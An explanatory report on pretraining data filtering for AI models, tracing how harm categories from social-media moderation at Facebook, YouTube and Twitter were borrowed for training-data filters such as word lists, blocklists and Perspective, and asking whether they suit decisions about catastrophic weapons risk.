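# Content-moderation harm categories and catastrophic-risk decisions about AI training data

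## What does a developer decide when it filters training data?

Pretraining data filtering means removing documents from the text that a large language model will learn from, before training starts. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from an enormous collection of text, much of it copied from the public internet. Some of that text is abusive or pornographic, some reveals people's home addresses, and a small part could help somebody build a weapon. To remove any of this, a developer needs a description of what to look for, usually a harm taxonomy, which is a list of defined categories of harmful content or conduct.

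Many of the categories that developers use to filter training data began as moderation categories. Social-media companies wrote categories such as hate speech, harassment and sexual content to decide what their users could post, and the people who write safety standards for chatbots drew up similar ones to decide what a chatbot could say. Many AI developers now also worry that a model might help a person make a weapon capable of killing thousands or carry out a very large cyberattack. Categories written to keep a conversation civil may not pick out the text that matters for these risks.

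### How a filter works

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of building a language model for a general readership. Developers first collect and clean text. In pretraining, the model then works through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm corrects its internal numbers, the weights, whenever it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The pretrained model has a broad stock of information but has not yet learned how to behave. Developers teach it this in post-training by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding it for giving more of them, and training it to refuse some requests.

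Filtering belongs between the collecting and the pretraining. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, give the procedure in its simplest form, as they carried it out at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude:

1. A classifier, which is a program that scores a document for membership of a category, gives every document in the collection a number for how harmful it appears.
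2. The developer sets a threshold.
3. Every document that scores above the threshold comes out.
4. The developer trains a model from scratch on what remains.

The filter targeted harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, such as nerve gas and anthrax. Some lists add high-yield explosives and use the abbreviation CBRNE. The researchers used a small language model as the classifier because a larger one, which did slightly better on test documents, would have cost too much to run over the whole collection. They topped up the filtered collection from a larger pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered models were trained on the same number of documents and differed only in which ones.

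A developer can save money by closely reviewing only some of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, first searched each document for a list of terms typical of the biology that concerned them. More than nine in ten documents had too few of these terms to need further review. A classifier could then review the rest, using less than one percent of the computation needed to train the model.

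Developers differ in what they filter for. Beam's developers report in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that they removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and that tailored detection of individual harms will come in later filters. OpenAI describes filtering one of its models for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", in a passage quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Both companies can fairly claim to have filtered for safety. Most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), but outsiders know little about how they do it. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep the details secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

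### Why removal differs from refusal

The more familiar safeguard is refusal, in which the model learns during post-training to decline dangerous requests. However, the model still has the knowledge needed to answer them. Users have found many ways to word requests so that it answers anyway, which is called jailbreaking. If the developer has published the weights, a user can also train the model a little further (fine-tuning) until it stops refusing.

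Filtering training data limits what a model knows. In a plain-language account of its research, *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI argues that a model that has never learned how bombs are made will give a bomb-maker little help, even if it answers everything he asks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a later user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. A determined user may still be able to teach the model what it missed. In October 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute tested filtering on models trained on proteins instead of prose, and reported in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that the method was effective and selective but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. EleutherAI also found that a filtered model can still use a dangerous document that somebody pastes into the conversation.

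A developer that removes text from its training data can't take into account who is asking, whereas safeguards on a finished model can vary by user. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights. Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners who defend critical software, while Fable 5 goes to the public with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If Anthropic had removed the relevant text before pretraining, the vetted partners' model would have had the same gaps as the public one. A company that monitors how people use its model can also act against particular customers. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development.

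Refusals are also easier to correct than pretraining filters. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier that checks what passes between user and model. Over several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company rewrote the classifier's rules to let more benign uses through and retrained the classifier, without having to change the underlying model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that when a developer draws a pretraining category badly, the mistake may come to light only at the end of a long training run, and correcting it may mean training again from the beginning.

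Some techniques could let a developer withhold sensitive knowledge from the public but not from trusted users. EleutherAI suggests that a company could keep sensitive material in a separate database and let the model consult it only when a trusted user is asking. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes another technique, which confines the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep it in the version for trusted users. With ordinary filtering, though, the vaccine researcher, the student and the poisoner all get the same model, so whoever writes the category has to decide in advance what to exclude, based on the document alone.

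### Hazard, harm and risk

In ordinary speech, people use "hazard", "harm" and "risk" almost interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion about filtering. A loose stair carpet is a hazard, and a hip broken by tripping on it is a harm. The risk depends on how many people use the stairs and how badly they are likely to fall.

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, keep the words apart. Their work is a standard test of how chatbots respond to dangerous or objectionable requests, published by MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, and they take their usage from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. For the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, give the example of a chemical plant,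 where the risk from an explosion is greater if many people live nearby. (They also define an "AI hazard" more narrowly, as an event or circumstance involving an AI system that could plausibly lead to harm. For sorting documents the broader sense is the useful one.)

A document in a training collection is at most a hazard. Removing it lowers a risk only if the model would have learned something from it that makes an attack more likely to happen, more likely to succeed, or worse when it does. If the same fact appears on a thousand other pages that the filter leaves alone, removing one page does not lower the risk. A category can describe a hazard without accounting for how likely or severe the harm is. Ghosh and colleagues say that they did not develop their taxonomy of hazardous content in chatbot responses "for assessing the risk of actual harm". Their test has a thousand prompts for each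 of twelve categories, so defamation gets as many prompts as weapons of mass destruction. That is a reasonable design for testing chatbot behaviour, but it does not imply that the two are equally bad.

For catastrophic risk, the harm that matters comes from what a model can do. A dangerous capability is an ability that could materially help someone cause large-scale harm. Most people who try to learn a hard subject from a textbook fail, but many would succeed with a patient tutor who notices each mistake and explains how to fix it. Developers fear that a model could be that tutor for someone making a weapon.

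Much of the knowledge involved is dual-use, which means that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Bengio and colleagues give the example of virology papers. Training on them may make a model better at assisting with harmful biology, but vaccine researchers read the same papers. A developer cannot separate the good material from the bad by vocabulary. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a study of how to train models on such subjects, points out that hazardous and benign knowledge in these fields share concepts and causal structure as well as words. Its method therefore leaves the hazardous sentences in the training text and puts a marker in front of them. Chen and colleagues, who did remove documents, treat how precisely anyone can target the harmful part as an open question.

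Filters sometimes remove harmless documents (false positives) and keep hazardous ones (false negatives). Lowering the threshold for removal reduces false negatives but increases false positives. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-remove because they wanted few false negatives. Part of the difficulty is that ordinary filters keep or remove whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* observes that hazardous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents.

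### Two documents

Suppose that a collection of training data contains a forum post and a scientific paper. The post is a long, vile attack that calls the members of some religion vermin. Reading it may hurt people, but it contains nothing that a person could use to hurt anyone. The paper, which is courteous and carefully referenced, explains how to get past a technical obstacle that would otherwise stop most people from making a biological weapon.

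A moderator working from a typical list will remove the post and may well pass the paper. The hate category in Ghosh and colleagues' standard covers responses that demean or dehumanise people because of their sensitive personal characteristics, and the post clearly falls under it. The weapons category is harder to apply. Under it, a chatbot may describe such weapons and give information about them, but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" their creation. The paper does not encourage or endorse anything, so the decision depends on the word "enable". For a training document, that word has to cover what a model could do after training on the paper together with millions of others, which no annotator can tell from reading the paper.

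A developer might have good reasons to remove the post, such as wanting a model less inclined to talk like that. But a propensity, meaning something a model tends to do, such as insult people or comply with bad requests, differs from knowledge and may respond differently to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a propensity like rudeness can emerge without any precise information, whereas scientific and engineering knowledge is exact and comes from a small subset of the training documents. A child who has never heard a particular insult can still be rude, but won't come up with the combination of a safe. If they are right, removing the few documents that contain such exact knowledge could work, while removing insults might do much less than one would expect. They offer this as a hypothesis to explain a puzzling set of results, and it still needs to be tested.

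### When a category is fit

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of a mass-casualty weapon or a large cyberattack. A category is suitable for decisions about this risk if it separates documents whose removal lowers the risk from those whose removal does not, and if filtering by it does not remove too much legitimate knowledge.

Whether a category is suitable therefore depends on its purpose. The hate category may be very good at keeping a chatbot decent and still be no help at all with the paper. Catching the dangerous documents also isn't enough, because a category like "anything about biology" would catch the paper along with every nursing manual in the collection. Developers have some reason to filter broadly, since Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when applied to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviours. How much useful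 material to lose is a judgement about whose work a model should be able to help with, which measurement can't settle.

The first half of the definition is at least a matter of fact, but researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists several unanswered questions, including how well filtering works for different harm categories and whether a model can learn a dangerous ability from innocuous documents that every filter would approve. One line of research tries to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names as a way to help developers choose safer data. Chen and O'Brien and their colleagues used a more direct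 method. They trained one model with the documents and another without them, then compared the two. Such experiments can be expensive, slow and prone to error, so most developers choose their categories without running one.

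## How did online platforms arrive at their harm categories?

In the 2000s, small teams at Facebook and YouTube began writing the moderation categories that AI developers later borrowed. Users were posting things that the companies did not want on their sites, and the teams had to decide what to delete.

Online platforms started with short lists of content to remove. In 2008, a Facebook moderator worked from about a page of instructions. Dave Willner, who joined the moderation team and later rewrote the rules, recalled it as a list of "things like Hitler and naked people". He didn't object to anything on the list, but it didn't explain why those things were banned, so moderators had no principles to apply to new kinds of content. Charlotte Willner, who had started a year before him, recalled that her training mainly taught moderators to take down a post if it made them feel bad.

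YouTube started in much the same way. In mid-2006, ten people working in shifts around the clock checked reported videos against a single page of bullet points about animal abuse, blood, nudity and pornography. The rules that YouTube showed its users in 2008 listed bomb making as "bad stuff", along with animal abuse, drug abuse, and under-age drinking and smoking. YouTube could list bomb making with under-age smoking, even though a bomb can do far more damage, because it was only deciding what it wanted visitors to find on a video site.

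### From gut feeling to written rules

Moderating by gut feeling works tolerably well when people have similar intuitions. Facebook's early moderators were mostly recent graduates in California, and its users were mostly American college students. In 2009 the company opened an office in Dublin and began to outsource moderation, and in 2010 it added an office in Hyderabad, India. Its users were also becoming more varied. Willner concluded that an instruction like "delete all racist speech" would no longer work, since even forty college students would disagree about what was racist.

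Lawyers distinguish between standards and rules. "Don't drive too fast" is a standard, and a limit of sixty-five miles an hour is a rule. A standard states what people care about and lets them fit it to the case, but two police officers may apply it differently. A rule is easy to apply and gives the same answer every time, but it also penalizes a careful driver doing seventy on an empty road.

Facebook chose to moderate by rules. Willner, who wrote the first draft in 2009, wanted any two moderators to reach the same judgement on the same post. His draft ran to about 15,000 words, and within a decade the moderators' manual had passed eighty pages. He called the work a form of technical writing, giving the example that moderators can reliably delete photos of orange hats but not photos of ugly clothes.

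The hard part was finding a feature in each category that moderators could easily observe. Jud Hoffman, the lawyer who ran Facebook's global policy, needed moderators to recognise threats that someone might carry out. They could not investigate the person making the threat, so his team had them check whether the post specified a time, a place, a method and a target. If it specified any three, the moderator removed it, and Facebook notified the authorities where that seemed appropriate. Moderators can apply this test quickly, without knowing the country or the dispute behind the threat. But it measures how specific a threat is, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the person is.

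Moderators had even less information for judging bullying. Bullying usually involves a history between two people and a difference in power, and moderators can't see either in a single post. Facebook mostly settled for believing the complainant. If a private individual reported that a post was about them and they didn't like it, the company took it down. Hoffman was sure that some people exploited this.

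Many of YouTube's new rules were exceptions to old ones. In 2007 its moderators removed a video of four men beating another man in a cell, under the rule against gratuitous violence. Journalists and protesters explained that an Egyptian human rights activist, Wael Abbas, had posted it to expose police abuse. Nicole Wong, the Google lawyer in charge of YouTube's policies, put the video back and made an exception for such cases. YouTube could not give every video this much thought. Uploads rose from twenty hours a minute in May 2009 to forty-eight in May 2011, and the company increasingly gave its moderators a written list of rules and exceptions to follow.

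For years, platforms published short summaries of their moderation rules and kept the full manuals private. The Guardian published leaked training documents for Facebook's moderators in May 2017, and Facebook released its internal guidelines in April 2018. Meta, Facebook's parent company, opens each category in its *Facebook Community Standards* with a "policy rationale" that explains the policy's aims. It then lists what users may not post, what moderators can judge only with more context, and what may stay up behind a warning or for adults only.

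### Why the rules keep changing

Platforms have kept revising their rules. In 2021 a German research institute, the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, created the Platform Governance Archive to track the changes. According to the institute's *Platform Governance Archive v2*, the archive has since grown to cover 79 policies from 18 platforms, which it monitors daily. It records 126 substantive changes to Facebook's terms of service, community guidelines and privacy policy between early 2007 and early 2021, or about nine a year. It records 90 changes for Twitter and 36 for YouTube, but the YouTube count leaves out the community guidelines, so YouTube's moderation rules may have changed just as often. The totals also count a reworded privacy clause the same as a new definition of hate speech.

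Bad publicity seems to be one cause. Over those years, sustained criticism in British and American news outlets predicted revisions at the three companies. Each additional unit of critical coverage since the last revision was associated with a six percent higher likelihood of another, and the association was strongest in the first three months. Revisions did not predict later criticism, which makes it less likely that the revisions caused the criticism, but a correlation can't prove that the coverage caused the revisions. News about government action against a platform was associated with fewer revisions, whereas one would expect more if companies were trying to preempt regulation.

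Twitter created some of its harm categories in response to a scandal. The company had long presented itself as a champion of free speech that did not police its users. In 2014, in a harassment campaign that became known as GamerGate, anonymous users sent rape and death threats to several women in the video-game industry and published their private information. Twitter, which had fewer rules than its rivals, received much of the blame. In 2015 it banned "revenge porn" and the promotion of violence against people on grounds such as race, religion, gender and disability.

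A category that protects groups of people can still be narrow. Facebook handled much of the difficulty of hate speech with one rule, which let users attack institutions, including countries and religions, but not groups of people. The rule allowed "I hate Islam" but not "I hate Muslims." In 2012 a video called *Innocence of Muslims*, which mocked the prophet Muhammad, provoked outrage and violence in several countries. Facebook's team watched it, found no statement against Muslims as people, and left it up. The rule kept the decision consistent but gave the team no way to take the violence into account. YouTube also found the video within its guidelines, though it temporarily blocked access in Libya and Egypt.

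Advertising puts a steadier pressure on the rules. Platforms make money when people stay and see advertisements. Users may leave in disgust if a company removes too little, but removing too much loses their trust and gives them less to look at. In *Custodians of the Internet* (2018), quoted in a Cato Institute review, Tarleton Gillespie calls moderation "in many ways, the commodity that platforms offer". On this view, nudity and gore matter to a platform because many people would rather not see them, whether or not anyone is harmed.

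American law left platforms free to write most of these categories as they liked, because it protects them from most lawsuits over what their users post. Images of child sexual abuse are an exception, since possessing them is a federal crime and platforms have to remove them. A program called PhotoDNA compares each upload with numerical signatures of known images and can block a match before anyone sees it, regardless of who uploaded it or why.

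Other countries' laws made the categories vary from place to place. In 2006 the Thai government threatened to block YouTube over twenty videos, some of which mocked the king. Wong thought the ones she saw were silly until she visited Thailand and saw how people felt about him. YouTube then blocked the videos in Thailand, except those that criticised the military, and left them up elsewhere.

### Meta's changes in 2025

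Politics can loosen harm categories as well as tighten them. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its hate speech rules and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg named "recent elections" as a catalyst, as Ortutay reported in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (2025).

*Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) describes the changes Meta made to its hate speech policy on 7 January. Meta replaced the term "hate speech" with "hateful conduct". It deleted a statement that such speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion", along with every mention of the offline violence that might result from it. It also explicitly allowed users to allege that people are mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. The effect of such posts on the people they describe probably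 did not change when Meta began to allow them.

The first figures appeared a few months later. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Meta was removing less content and said it had halved its mistakes, while the prevalence of rule-breaking content had "largely remained unchanged for most problem areas". Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception, rising from 0.06–0.07 percent at the end of 2024 to 0.09 percent in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the rise to more people sharing such material and to its own efforts to make fewer mistakes. Bullying and harassment also rose.

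These figures are hard to interpret because Meta counts only violations of the rules in force at the time. Once Meta permits an insult, that insult no longer counts, so prevalence can hold steady while users see more of it. How reviewers are trained also affects the figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) recorded more nudity and more violent content on both Facebook and Instagram, but attributed the increases largely to changes in reviewer training and procedures that altered how reviewers labelled the samples.

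Meta now also publishes its "enforcement precision", the share of its removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) described the error rate for the following quarter as mostly steady, except that the number of false positives more than doubled. By the middle of 2026, precision averaged around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Precision does not measure false negatives, which matter more than mistaken removals when a missed item could help somebody kill a large number of people.

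Arguments over the rules continue. In September 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, overruled the company's choice to leave up a faked video of a British local politician. The board found that the video contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). In October its co-chairs issued a statement about election integrity, prompted by Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of elections in Brazil (Oversight Board, 2026).

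### Weapons in the rulebooks

Platforms divide posts about weapons among several categories, depending on what the user is doing. Selling a rifle, threatening to take one to a school and praising a gunman fall under different policies, even if all three posts use the same photograph.

Platforms cover sales in their rules on commerce and praise in their rules on extremism. Meta forbids advertisements that promote the sale or use of weapons, ammunition or explosives, and has a further policy on restricted goods. YouTube's *Violent extremist or criminal organizations policy* bans content "intended to praise, promote, or aid" such organisations, though it may allow exceptions for documentaries, education, science and art.

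Meta's *Violence and incitement* policy covers both threats and instructions. Meta removes threats that could lead to death, whoever the target is, and threats to bring weapons to places such as schools, churches and polling stations. A post saying that terrorists deserve to die may stay up, because Meta makes allowances for how people talk and doesn't treat such a statement as a credible threat without specific evidence that it is one.

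Meta's policy is stricter about instructions for explosives than about instructions for other weapons. Meta removes instructions for making or using other weapons if they come with "language explicitly stating the goal to seriously injure or kill people", or with imagery that shows or simulates the result. Even then, the post may stay up if the context is non-violent, such as martial arts or military training. Meta removes instructions for explosives unless the context establishes a non-violent purpose, such as fireworks or fishing. Bomb instructions posted without a stated purpose may therefore be removed where gun instructions would be allowed.

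The emphasis on purpose dates back at least to an earlier published version of Facebook's rules, reproduced by Gizmodo, which prohibited weapons instructions "if the goal is to injure or kill people". YouTube's *Harmful or dangerous content policy* similarly bans instructions for activities "meant to kill or severely harm others" and for explosives "meant to injure or kill others". YouTube, too, may make an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic material, though it warns that adding "Don't try this at home" is not enough.

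YouTube's rule on hacking moved towards the same test. In 2019 the company banned "instructional hacking and phishing", which covered videos showing people how to get past secure computer systems. NDTV reported that the ban puzzled video makers. A lesson in breaking into computers may look much the same whether it is meant for criminals or for the people a bank employs to test its defences. The current rule covers demonstrations "with the intent to steal credentials, compromise personal data, or cause serious harm". This wording is less likely to catch security teachers, but it requires moderators to judge the demonstrator's intent.

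The companies' policies give mass-casualty weapons very little attention. Neither Meta's violence policy nor YouTube's policy on dangerous content mentions biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The word "chemicals" appears once on YouTube's page, in a passage about swallowing things such as detergent on a dare. YouTube's general ban on instructions meant to kill would cover a chemical weapon if a moderator could tell what the instructions were for.

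The European Union deals with such weapons more directly in its Terrorist Content Online Regulation of 2021. Under Article 2(7), terrorist content includes instruction in how to make or use explosives, guns, other weapons or dangerous substances, if it is "for the purpose of committing or contributing to the commission of" a terrorist offence. The regulation's preamble also names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear substances. A national authority can order a platform to take such material down within an hour. An authority may also find that a platform is exposed to terrorist content, for example because it has received two or more final removal orders in a year. The platform must then address the problem in its own terms and conditions, which can make the legal definition part of the company's rules.

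Purpose matters in the law as well. Article 1(3) exempts material that people share for education, journalism, art or research, and requires an assessment of the "true purpose" of sharing it. The preamble directs authorities and platforms to consider the material's wording, context and potential for harm, and to give weight to whether it comes from a listed terrorist group.

The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed experts who work with this definition for *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026). Most of them, including most of those from the authorities that issue removal orders, wanted it to be clearer. Some pointed out that it relies on definitions from criminal law, where courts have proper procedures for examining a defendant's intent, and that these definitions are poorly suited to quick administrative decisions. Some officials respond by ordering removals only in clear-cut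 cases. Some of the academics and campaigners would prefer much narrower categories of material to be removed whatever its context or intent, such as footage of beheadings. That might work for an image that is objectionable in itself, but it would be harder with instructions, which can serve a legitimate user and a terrorist equally well.

### What a moderator judges

One case from the war in Sudan tested the instructions rule. Meta's *Weapons Post Linked to Sudan’s Conflict* describes a Facebook post with a diagram and an Arabic caption explaining how to make an improvised incendiary weapon. The post ended by declaring support for the Sudanese army. Meta's automated system removed it under the violence policy. When the user appealed, a human reviewer decided that the post broke the policy on restricted goods instead. After a further appeal to the Oversight Board, Meta went back to classifying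 the post under the violence policy.

The board agreed that the post broke the weapons rule, whatever the poster intended. Moderators can't observe intent directly, so in practice they judge the purpose that appears in the words and pictures. The disagreement about categories made little difference to the outcome because either policy was enough to keep the post off Facebook.

Most categories in these rulebooks are for judging posts that other people can see. The EU regulation applies only to material available to a potentially unlimited number of people, so it does not cover a bomb manual that one person emails to another. A moderator considers whether the speaker is, for example, threatening, praising, condemning or teaching, and how the post may affect its audience. In 2017 YouTube's *Policies and Safety* page described harmful or dangerous videos as ones that "encourage others to do things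 that might cause them to get badly hurt". A reviewer could learn to recognise such encouragement. The rules on instructions do not require the reviewer to know which step in making a weapon is the difficult one, or whether the post explains it.

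## How did moderation categories come to be used on training data?

The earliest modern language models needed no harm categories because their developers chose text that other people had already vetted. Google, for instance, trained BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books without any filtering, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2026). Developers who wanted more text turned to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes a lot of pornography and abuse. To remove it, they mostly used tools that others had built to clean up comment sections and search results.

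### Word lists and blocklists

In 2020 Google researchers made a training collection called C4 from Common Crawl, leaving out text that contained any word from a public list by the stock-photo company Shutterstock, titled "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene and Otherwise Bad Words". When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran the list over a newer sample of Common Crawl, the most common matches included "sex", "porn" and "nude". They also tried a list of hate-speech terms adapted from a database called Hatebase, and its most common matches included "slave" and even "married to". A paper on the chemistry of weapons could contain no term from either list and so stay in the training data.

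Word lists are crude, but they take little computing power, and developers have kept using them. OpenAI combined one with its own classifiers to find and remove erotic text from GPT-4's training data, according to *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure that EU law requires, lists keyword rules among the methods the company may use to exclude illegal material.

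A blocklist filters by web address instead of by words, so the developer drops every page from a listed site, whatever the page contains. Meta did this for Llama 3, and the makers of FineWeb, a widely used open dataset, did it with lists such as UT1. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) points out that this may remove much of the pornography but does not directly address other kinds of toxic text. Blocklists suit sites that specialise in something objectionable. A scientific journal that has published one dangerous paper among thousands of harmless ones will not be on the list, and nobody would want it there. Developers still block by site. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI excluded sites known for persistent copyright infringement, with the help of a US government list of piracy markets.

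### Perspective and its descendants

In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, released Perspective, a free service that gave any short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Publishers such as the New York Times used it to moderate readers' comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that was likely to make people leave a discussion. That definition suits newspaper comments, but a developer who filtered training data by the same score would remove rude documents and keep a politely written paper about making a weapon.

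Researchers liked Perspective because it was free and fast and returned a single number. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 29 in which researchers used it to filter pretraining data. Google and its laboratory DeepMind were among the developers that reported doing so.

Perspective had faults that mattered more for filtering training data than for moderating comments, the job it was built for. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw left out of its documentation, so a developer who submitted a whole web page got a score for only the opening lines. It too often flagged African-American English and writing by or about gay and transgender people, so filtering with it removed a larger share of this text than of other text. Jigsaw also retrained it without telling most users. When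 researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. Two developers who used the same threshold in different years may therefore have filtered by quite different standards without knowing it.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company will keep Perspective running until 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another service. It stopped accepting new access requests in February.

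Jigsaw's definition of toxicity will stay in use after the closure, because Jigsaw also published large sets of labelled comments and ran public competitions on them. Other people used these comments to train small classifiers that developers can run on their own machines, so a developer can apply a definition written for newspaper comments without dealing with Jigsaw. The most popular of these classifiers is Detoxify, whose documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". The makers of Dolma, an open dataset of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), trained fast classifiers on Jigsaw's data to detect text in two categories, "hate" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). Another team, described in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025), trained one classifier on Jigsaw's comments and a second on pornography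 that Perspective had labelled.

### What the filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier made the most systematic study of these practices. They collected 55 technical reports on English-language models, mostly by taking the high-ranking models on six public leaderboards, and sorted what the developers did into eight strategies:

- using only reputable sources, as with BERT;
- following recommendations, such as links that Reddit users had upvoted at least three times;
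- keeping pages that resemble high-quality text such as Wikipedia, as OpenAI did for GPT-3;
- scoring text with a toxicity classifier, as with Alibaba's Qwen and the Dolma dataset;
- applying word lists or other simple rules, as with C4;
- blocking listed sites, as with Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi;
- involving people, for example by having volunteers draw up a list of sites worth including;
- applying the company's own safety policy, as with Google's Gemini.

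The study found no information about harm filtering for ten models or model families: Alpaca, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, Grok-2, Jamba, Mixtral, Nova, Reka and Zephyr. GPT-4 should not be on this list, because OpenAI did describe its filter for erotic text. The developers of the other nine may have removed harmful content without reporting it. The study also counted content as harmful only if it might hurt groups vulnerable to discrimination, so it did not cover filters for weapons knowledge.

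Over time, developers disclosed less about their filtering. Google released C4 in both filtered and unfiltered versions, so anyone could see what the filter removed. Most later developers described their methods in a sentence or two and did not release their filtering code or datasets. Stranisci and Hardmeier think interest in filtering fell as companies began relying on post-training to control how models behave.

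They then tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 documents. They looked for the names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and sorted these people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", which covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in the West. The samples averaged about 128,000 mentions of these people, and two-thirds of the mentions were of Western men. The table gives the percentage of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

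| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Classifier trained on Jigsaw comments | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
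| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Every word list and toxicity classifier removed mentions of a group of women at the highest rate. For Perspective the gap is too small to mean much, but profanity-check removed mentions of Western women about four times as often as mentions of Western men. This is partly because the filters were finding pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions they removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. A developer may be content with that result, but it leaves fewer women in the training data, and the samples had far fewer women than men to begin with.

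The filters also flagged different sentences as harmful, though they were all supposed to detect roughly the same thing. The Jigsaw-trained classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check caught only 36 percent of the sentences the Jigsaw-trained classifier flagged. Perspective flagged 459 at the high threshold the researchers set. A developer's report that it "removed toxic content" therefore tells outsiders very little unless they know which tool it used and at what threshold.

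Quality filters turned out to be a poor substitute for harm filters, because they kept sentences flagged as harmful at a higher rate than sentences in general. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85 percent of all sentences and about 90 percent of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. The Reddit-based filter kept 55 percent of all sentences and 69 percent of the flagged ones. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not test for dangerous knowledge, but a quality filter would probably do even worse with it, since scientific papers are the sort of well-edited text that such filters are designed to keep.

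### Discussing harm and promoting it

Word lists and simple toxicity scores tend not to distinguish writing about harm from writing that is itself harmful. For example, a filter may remove a medical article on preventing suicide because it contains the word "self-harm". Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft set out to fix this in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. They use five harm categories: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. In each category, they grade a page as Safe if it is unrelated to the harm, Topical if it discusses the harm neutrally or usefully, and Toxic if it promotes the harm or helps people do it. Under illegal activities, a tutorial on ethical hacking is Topical and a detailed guide to financial fraud is Toxic. They aim to filter out the Toxic pages and keep the Topical ones, which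 they think a model needs to be competent.

The researchers wrote instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade pages in this way and tested them on 491 web pages that two experts had labelled. GPT-4o found 79 percent of the pages that the experts had called Toxic. Perspective found 51 percent, even though the researchers fed it each page in short pieces and took the highest score. GPT-4o had the most trouble with news pages that merely report someone's hateful remarks. The researchers then used GPT-4o's grades to train HarmFormer, a smaller classifier that is cheaper to run and had similar trouble with these pages.

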